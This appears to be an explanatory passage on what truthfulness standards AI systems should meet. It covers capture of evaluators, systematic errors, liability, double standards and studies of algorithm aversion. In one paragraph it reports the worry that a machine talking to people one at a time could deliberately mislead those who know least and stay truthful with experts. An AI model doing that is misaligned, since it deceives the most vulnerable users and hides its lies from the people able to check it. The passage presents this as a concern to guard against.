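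A more political objection is that whoever controls the evaluators could use them for censorship or propaganda. Evans and colleagues take this seriously, and would have evaluators concentrate on blatant falsehoods, allow dissent with caveats, and keep reviewing past rulings so that mistakes don't become permanent. Critics can reply that evaluators would still have a lot of discretion. A fact-checker who reads "there were no guns" literally will call it false if there was one gun, while one who takes it to mean "hardly any" may call it true. If a fact-checker reads one party's statements literally and the other's generously, each verdict can look defensible on its own. An official certificate might also make things worse by persuading people to trust a machine that repeats the government's line.

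Having several evaluators helps only if none has too much power. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 20% chance of falling under some group's control. The chance that at least one does is 67%, but the chance that all five do is only 0.03%. Five evaluators are therefore more dangerous than one if each can ban a statement by itself, but much safer if they only publish their verdicts and users can compare them.

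These objections are strongest for political questions and much weaker for most of what people ask, such as how a drug works or when a shop closes. A fair comparison would count both the evaluators' mistakes and how often people would be misled without any evaluators.

### Reasons to ask more of machines

One reason for a higher standard is that a single machine can repeat its mistake everywhere. If every doctor uses the same machine, a second opinion will repeat the machine's mistakes, even if the machine makes no more of them than a doctor would.

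This is a good reason to look especially hard for systematic errors, though not necessarily to demand a lower overall error rate. But a developer who finds such an error can correct it in every copy at once, whereas retraining every doctor would take much longer.

Evans and colleagues are more worried that a machine could deliberately choose whom to mislead. When a newspaper prints a lie, experts can read the same words as everyone else and object. A machine that talks to people one at a time could mislead those who know least about a subject and tell the truth to those who would notice a lie.

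Another reason for a strict standard is that a person who lies for a company may be personally liable, but courts can't punish a machine in the same way. By itself, this supports making developers or owners responsible for what their machines say, but doesn't show how accurate the machines should be. If nobody is responsible, however, a strict standard may be users' only protection.

A high standard of care may also be easier to impose on machines, because evaluators could monitor a machine's statements much more closely than a person's and a machine has a weaker claim to free speech. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that can look up a fact in seconds, but less so for self-driving cars. If human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year on some set of journeys and machines would cause 800, each year spent waiting for a better machine means 200 more deaths. Waiting could still be right if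 early crashes would turn the public against the technology for much longer than the wait itself.

### Whether this is a double standard

Philosophers have debated double standards for AI mainly over transparency. According to Mainz and colleagues, some think that machines shouldn't have to explain their decisions any better than people do, and others think they should. The same dispute arises over accuracy. Holding a machine to a stricter standard only because it is a machine is unfair, or at least irrational.

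Most of the reasons above would apply to people in the same position. Nobody checks a doctor's every remark, but a committee may spend months checking a guideline that every doctor will follow, because a mistake in it would harm many more patients. Treating a widely used machine more like the guideline than like the doctor isn't a double standard. By the same reasoning, a machine that only one clinic uses, under a doctor's supervision, might not need to meet a higher standard than the clinic's staff.

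Turing's suspicion that people would show machines no mercy has some experimental support. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with pay that depended on accuracy. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

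However, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people generally followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible, because people may start out trusting algorithms and then lose that trust quickly after a mistake. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

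Losing trust in a machine after one mistake can be reasonable. A tired doctor who misreads a scan may read the next one correctly, but a machine that misreads it may misread every similar scan until someone fixes the fault. That doesn't excuse the participants who chose the human after seeing the model forecast better overall, despite its mistakes.
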